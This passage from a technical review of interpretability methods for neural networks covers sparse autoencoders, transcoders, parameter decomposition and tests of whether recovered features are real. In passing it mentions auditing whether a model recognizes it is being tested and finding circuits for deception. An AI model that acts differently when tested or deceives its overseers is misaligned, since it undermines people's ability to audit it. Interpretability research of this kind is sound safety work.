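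Defenders also argue that a readable basis is useful even if it isn't the model's own. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", we still learn that the model represents red things. We can also add up the two atoms' effects on later layers to estimate the effect of "red". Critics answer that one could defend neurons in the same way, since they describe a layer without any error and every feature is some combination of them. The difficult part is finding the right combinations, and having to consult later layers to do so concedes that the activations weren't enough. (This answer assumes that neurons themselves are hard to read, which Cammarata disputes.)

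How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognizes when it is being tested may need only a reliable detector. Someone who wants to edit the model or predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs has much more reason to care which variables it uses.

### Directions that affect the next layer

One way to bring in the computation is to use derivatives, as the Jacobian lens does for words. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, built a basis for whole networks this way. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, they did the following in each layer:

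1. They found the principal components, dropped directions in which the activations hardly vary, and rescaled the others to have equal variance.
2. For every input, they computed the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to this layer's directions. They stacked these Jacobians into one tall matrix and took its singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions ranked by their effect on the next layer.
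3. They used these directions as the new basis, dropped those with almost no effect, and scaled the rest by the size of their effect.

In the x² example, this leaves a single feature, which is the network's output.

The method worked fairly well on small networks. Across five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, about 14 principal components in the middle layer seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with only 3 directions in the new basis. In a small image classifier, the new basis had one direction per layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction.

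The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position, but most of the others were no easier to interpret than principal components. A likely reason is that the method allows at most one feature per dimension, so it can't separate features in superposition.

### Decomposing effects instead of activations

An SAE can find more features than its input has dimensions, and one can train it on something other than activations. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) trains SAEs on neurons' contributions to the output. In the simplest version, a neuron's contribution is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a derivative of 0 contributes nothing, and one with an activation of 2 and a derivative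 of −3 contributes −6. The paper's method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients instead of a single derivative.

On the image classifier ResNet-50, CODEC decomposed channels' contributions to the score of the network's top class into atoms, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. These atoms correlated more strongly with image classes than atoms learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers. Some of this is expected, because the contributions are calculated for whichever class the network chose. Removing channels is a better test. For the class "black widow", removing the 2 percent of channels picked out by two atoms greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than activations did. Contributions also did better than activations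 on a vision transformer, though the interventions there were less effective overall. Nobody has yet used CODEC to interpret a language model. Doing so would require choosing an output to explain, and could miss features that matter only for other outputs.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, go further and replace the activation with a description of what the network does near it. For some part of a network with Jacobian J, the centroid at a given input is

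μ = Jᵀ1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. This is the sum of the rows of J, or equivalently the gradient of the sum of the outputs. If we treat the x² network as one part with input x, its centroid is the slope of the approximation, which is 1, 3 or 5 depending on whether x is between 0 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. Inputs that a ReLU network handles with the same active neurons have the same centroid. The hypothesis is that the model's features are directions among the centroids, so researchers can apply SAEs and probes to centroids as they would to activations. Computing centroids takes only 10 to 15 percent longer than extracting activations.

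An experiment with colored images of clothing tested the second premise, that unused structure survives in the activations. The researchers varied how well an image's color predicted its class, trained networks to predict the class, and then trained linear probes to recover the color. Probes on activations could recover the color even when it was useless for the task, whereas probes on centroids could recover it only to the extent that it was useful. The centroid result is what one would want from a method that finds the features of the model.

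The other results are promising but less direct. For the vision model DINOv2, classifiers that used SAE codes were more accurate on new images when the SAE was trained on centroids. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text were better at identifying true statements when they used centroids.

Centroids also discard information. If a feature raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, the two derivatives cancel in the sum and the feature doesn't appear in the centroid. If part of a network is linear, that part's centroid is the same for every input, however much the activations vary. So a sparse code for a centroid doesn't decompose the activation or show how strongly each feature is present.

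### Predicting what a block computes

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. It therefore uses the block's function instead of its derivatives. Each unit has one vector that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it, much like a neuron. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that transcoder units generally had more accurate descriptions than SAE atoms at the same reconstruction error. The two had similar levels of absorption, although those measurements were noisy.

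Better descriptions of units don't show that the model computes with those units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this with a small language model whose units they knew. The model was trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active keep their values at each token. The neurons are easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary model with the same loss.

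The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, giving both the right number of units and the right sparsity. They then compared each neuron's output vector with the closest vector in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. By the earlier estimate with C = 2, recovering 8 active features out of 8,192 takes about 111 dimensions, and this model has 256. So a lack of information in the activations probably doesn't explain the SAE's lower score, although that estimate assumes a known dictionary.

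The comparison favors the transcoder because this block, unlike an ordinary MLP block, computes almost exactly the kind of function a transcoder can represent. Even with this advantage, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far from exact recovery. Transcoders can also learn structure that the model doesn't use. For example, if a block only rotates a curve, a transcoder can divide the input curve into segments and map each one to its rotated position, even though the block doesn't divide the curve.

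### Decomposing the weights

A network's weights define its whole computation, but finding features from the weights alone is difficult because they also contain irrelevant structure. Suppose one unit writes to the residual stream along the earlier "dog" direction and another reads along the "puppy" direction, which has an inner product of 0.8 with the first. The weights then imply a strong connection between the units, even if it plays no useful role in anything the model does. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. They note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens. Finding the connections that matter therefore requires data as well as weights.

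Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use both. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where each term, called a subcomponent, reads the activation along v and writes along u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and checks that the model's output hardly changes. Training penalizes high importance, so that the model needs only a few subcomponents at each token.

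The output has to stay the same for every permitted choice of these numbers. VPD tests random choices and searches for the most damaging ones, whereas its predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used only random ones. Requiring the output to stay the same discourages splitting. Suppose VPD replaced a single weight of 1 with two copies, one for each of two contexts, and a remainder of −1 to keep the total correct. Keeping only the copy for the current context would give the right output, but switching on the other copy as well would double the output.

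VPD also avoids the problem with the animals and attributes, at least in principle, because its subcomponents have to add up to the weights rather than the activations. One subcomponent can read "elephant" and another "size" from the same activation, and each can have the value that the model uses.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents in its 24 weight matrices, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. When they trained decompositions with room for between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is strong evidence that VPD doesn't split features the way transcoders do.

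The evidence that the decomposition is complete is weaker. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to about 3, roughly what the model would reach with a tenth of the training compute. A longer search for damaging choices also found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that have a huge effect. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 40 after 320. VPD had a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders trained in the standard way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objectives.

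Unlike transcoders, VPD also decomposes attention blocks. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents seemed to direct attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, which someone studying the heads separately could miss. The researchers also tested whether subcomponents are useful for editing, on a case they chose because it looked easy. They changed the output of a subcomponent that predicts emoticons so that the model would complete more of them with "o". The edit worked, with fewer side effects on unrelated text than conventional fine-tuning on 10 examples but more than fine-tuning on 947.

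In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter objected that it relies on each subcomponent mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits of most interest, such as those for deception, might be active on many. VPD can find subcomponents that are nearly always in use, such as the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, both of which are important on more than 96 percent of tokens. But according to a reply in the discussion, the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token.

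## Testing whether the recovered features are correct

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers measure things that a correct decomposition should have, although an incorrect one might have them too. There are five main kinds of test:

1. **Reconstruction** measures how closely the recovered parts add up to the activation. It shows how much they leave out, but not whether they are the right parts.
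2. **Interpretability** tests ask whether someone can describe what makes an atom active. An atom can pass without playing any role in the network.
3. **Detection** tests ask whether an atom is active when a known concept is present. They can show that a code contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.
4. **Causal** tests change an atom's strength and check whether the output changes as expected. They can show that the network uses something close to the atom.
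5. **Recovery** tests use artificial activations made from features that the researchers chose. They show directly whether a method finds the right features, but real activations may be different.

Agreement between training runs can also expose a bad dictionary, though it can't confirm a good one.

### Interpretability as a stand-in for correctness

Klindt and colleagues argue that interpretability can be used to judge whether recovered features are correct. Suppose every feature has an interpretability score between 0 and 1, the true features all score 1, and any mixture of two true features scores less. For example, an "elephant" detector is easier to understand than one that responds to both elephants and balls. The average score of a set of recovered features is then highest when each of them matches one true feature, in any order. If this is right, searching for the most interpretable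 directions would remove the unknown linear mixture that the theorems about training do not determine.

However, some mixtures are easy to interpret. An atom that combines "short" with "starts with S" has an obvious description, and so does a "red triangle" atom in a network that represents color and shape separately.

Judgments of interpretability also depend on context. In the word intrusion task, people pick out the word that doesn't belong in a list. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple", "orange" and "android". The intruder is "android" if the list is about fruit, but "orange" if it is about operating systems. A score based on how similar people find each pair of words can't capture this.

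The word intrusion task provided some of the earliest evidence for sparse codes. In a 2015 study that Klindt and colleagues cite, people found the intruder 57 percent of the time when the lists came from ordinary word embeddings (vectors that represent words) and 71 percent of the time when they came from sparse codes of the same embeddings. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) automated the judgment for images by measuring how similar a direction's five most activating images are to each other. Directions from a clustering algorithm scored higher than both individual neurons and sparse autoencoder directions. But the similarity measure agreed only moderately with human judgments, and mainly in early layers.

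### Scoring descriptions automatically

People can't inspect millions of atoms, so language models now usually write a description of each atom and test it by predicting the atom's activity on new text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also recomputed its description scores on randomly chosen text to check that they didn't depend on using the strongest activations.

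In later tests, a judge often decides only whether the atom is active in a passage, and the atom is active in half of the passages. This even split makes rare atoms look better understood than they are. Suppose an atom is active in one passage in 10,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time whether or not the atom is active. In a million ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 50,000.

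An atom's precision is the share of its activations in which the concept is present, and its recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the atom is active. Tests that start from an atom's own activations mostly measure precision. To measure recall, researchers need examples of the concept found without using the atom. Absorption is a failure of recall, so tests of precision can miss it.

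### Labels that fail on closer inspection

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined individual atoms in the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. One atom in layer 18, labeled as mentions of coffee, mostly fit its label. It was active on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favorite drink. But its recall was imperfect, since it was not active on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema".

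Other labels were wrong. An atom in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a "casket" instead. Another atom, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on exposure in photography.

These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often labels fail. A wrong label would mislead an auditor who read nothing else, but it doesn't mean that the atom is wrong. Layer 29 is close to the output of this 32-layer model, so a feature for words that begin with "coff" would be quite natural there. The steering result supports this reading, because suppressing the atom removed the word "coffin" but left the idea of a coffin intact.

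### Are the most active atoms the clearest?

Average scores give every atom the same weight, but a few atoms account for much of the activity in a typical code. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each atom's dominance, its average share of the total strength in the codes. They compared the most dominant quarter of atoms with the rest across more than 600 SAEs.

They also used a harder test of descriptions. The judge sees three passages, one each from the low, middle and high ranges of an atom's activation, and has to rank them using only the description. Guessing would be right one time in six. To check the test, they made false descriptions of 80 artificial features by swapping what caused high and middle activations. The correct description scored higher than the false one in all 80 cases on the ranking test, but in at most 22 on tests of only whether a feature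 is active.

The judge ranked all three passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of atoms, compared with 64.1 percent for the others. This gap is small overall, but it was 5 to 6 percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and absent for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. This is a reason to check the dominant atoms separately, but it doesn't suggest that they are generally uninterpretable.

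In the median SAE, dominant atoms also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active atom, where near-duplicates are atoms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Some near-duplicates write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one example from Pythia-160M, one atom was active around "the" and the other around possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet adding either direction to the residual stream changed the output in almost the same way. If this is common, lists of active atoms can make one feature look like several, because different atoms represent it in different contexts.

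### Random networks as a control

If interpretability scores measure what a network has learned, they should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights. In a further control, they replaced each token's starting vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

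They then tested descriptions of 100 atoms from each SAE by asking a language model whether the tokens highlighted in a passage matched the description. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. The trained networks had a larger advantage in smaller models. Training on ten times as much text gave similar results in the models they checked.

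In random networks, most atoms were active on one or a few tokens. For example, one atom in layer 20 of a completely random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In trained networks, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of them still had accurate descriptions. Measuring how widely an atom's activity is spread across tokens reveals a difference between random and trained networks that the average score does not show.

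A random network can have interpretable atoms because its input is already sparse. If an activation is a sparse sum, a = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wa = (WD)z,

which has the same code with different directions. Heap and colleagues show in toy examples that nonlinear random layers can also preserve sparse structure, or even increase it. An SAE on a random network may thus be correctly recovering features of the text. They emphasize that their result doesn't mean SAEs on trained networks find nothing more, only that a high average score can't show that they do.

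### Finding and changing known concepts

Detection tests use labeled examples instead of descriptions. In sparse probing, researchers pick the atom whose average strength differs most between texts with and without a concept, then train a classifier on that atom alone. *SAEBench* (2025) combines this with tests of reconstruction, interpretability and disentanglement (how well a dictionary separates one concept from another). Matryoshka SAEs were much better at disentanglement than other designs, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore mean choosing one that is worse for most purposes.

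A more demanding test compares SAEs with methods that don't use them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE codes with ordinary ones, including when labels were scarce or unreliable. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering and concept detection, found that prompting a model steered it better than SAEs did. The difference between the average activations with and without a concept was also better than SAEs at detecting it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

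These results are evidence against using SAEs on known concepts, but they don't show that the atoms are wrong. An SAE's code leaves out part of the activation, so a classifier trained on the code has less information than one trained on the activation itself. Ordinary probes also need labels, so they can't find a concept nobody has thought of. Still, if an SAE had found the model's own feature for a concept, we would expect a single atom to do about as well as a probe.

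### Random directions as a control

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In one, the atoms are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
- In another, the encoder vectors are random and never change, but the atoms and activation thresholds train normally.
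- In the third, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The editing test checks whether researchers can change one fact by editing atom strengths, without changing others. To edit "Paris is in France", for example, they replace some of the atom strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for preserving the others.

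The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 atoms in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Detection with one atom | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On descriptions, the ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the version whose atoms were kept close to their random starting values scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match ordinary SAEs, and that current tests therefore can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

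The claim that restricted SAEs match ordinary ones is too strong, because it relies on the best restricted version for each test, and no single version does well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons in two language models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

The versions are also less random than they sound. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any feature direction is nearly perpendicular to a random starting direction. An atom that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, far above chance. In the version with random atoms, the trained encoder can still learn when a concept is present. Detection tests and descriptions depend only on the encoder's output, so they can't show that the atoms are random.

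The editing test has a different problem in that doing nothing scores about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact but never changes the target. In the other two layers tested, ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One restricted SAE for Llama 3 8B scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance. A tie between SAEs in those two layers is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well.

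The comparison is still useful despite these problems. A random encoder detected concepts with 64 percent accuracy, which is a better baseline than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs, and recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new design.

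### Fifteen atoms for names

Even when atoms pass several of these tests, they may describe only part of an activation. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied a task that requires GPT-2 Small to keep track of names. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to" with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 atoms, about 87 of them active at a time, on layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts.

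Some atoms were strongly active when a particular name was the correct answer. Each of the ten most selective atoms perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts that didn't contain that name. The whole SAE explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the activations, but the fifteen atoms identified with names explained only 30.7 percent.

The feature "Mary is the answer" leaves most of such an activation unexplained. The rest might represent the place, the object, the structure of the sentence, or something nobody has looked for. It is therefore more accurate to call a feature one of the active features than "the" active feature, and to report how much of the activation the named features account for.

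The 30.7 percent doesn't measure importance, though, since the word directions of the Jacobian lens explain even less variance but have a large effect on multi-step answers. The 99.7 percent was easier to reach because every prompt followed much the same template, with 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects, which left the SAE little variety to reconstruct.

Munigety also tested the atoms' causal effects. The model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, averaged about 3.7. Suppressing a single atom lowered the difference by about 0.7 when the atom's name was the answer and had almost no effect otherwise. With all fifteen atoms suppressed, the model still got 98 percent of prompts right. Munigety attributes this to other parts of the activation carrying the same information. But each atom is specific to one name, so suppressing all fifteen probably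 removes only one or two relevant atoms from any given prompt. Suppressing every atom that responds to the correct name would be more informative.

Rewording the prompts left the atoms active on the right names but reduced the effect of suppressing them from 0.89 to 0.42. An atom can therefore remain a reliable detector while becoming much less useful for changing what the model does. For names that weren't in the training prompts, the strongest atom was always one of three outside the ten most selective, and the same atom was strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Which atoms seem to be the name features therefore depends on which names the researcher tests.

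### Planted features

Only artificial data allow a direct check. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of atoms and the right sparsity.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common features.

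Plascencia's SAEs also reconstructed well without recovering the features, but their codes were far too dense. These codes had about the right number of active atoms, so density can't explain the failure here. The task was very hard, however. By the earlier estimate with C = 2, finding 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions even with a known dictionary, twice as many as these activations had. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned when all features were equally common, but not that TopK is better on language models, where its restricted versions were again competitive with the ordinary SAE.

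Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, in which features are correlated and some are more specific versions of others. They argue that tests on language models are too noisy to distinguish good designs from slightly better ones. They construct their data as sparse sums of fixed directions, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model, although one that succeeds could still fail there.

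When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark, TopK again recovered the features best. With 100 active atoms, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. This is hard to reconcile with the strong results for Matryoshka SAEs in *SAEBench*. The discrepancy may be because Korznikov and colleagues reused the training settings from their own experiment instead of tuning each design for the new data.

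Researchers can also use planted features to test the evaluation metrics themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with 35 SAEs trained on this kind of data, three deliberately damaged SAEs, and an "oracle" that has the true directions and returns the exact strengths. A metric that measures correctness should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs last.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that matching pursuit SAEs can reconstruct activations better by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. The earlier evidence for these SAEs on vision models was mainly that they reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. On this benchmark, they did so without recovering the features better, so the vision results are weaker evidence for matching pursuit than they first seemed.
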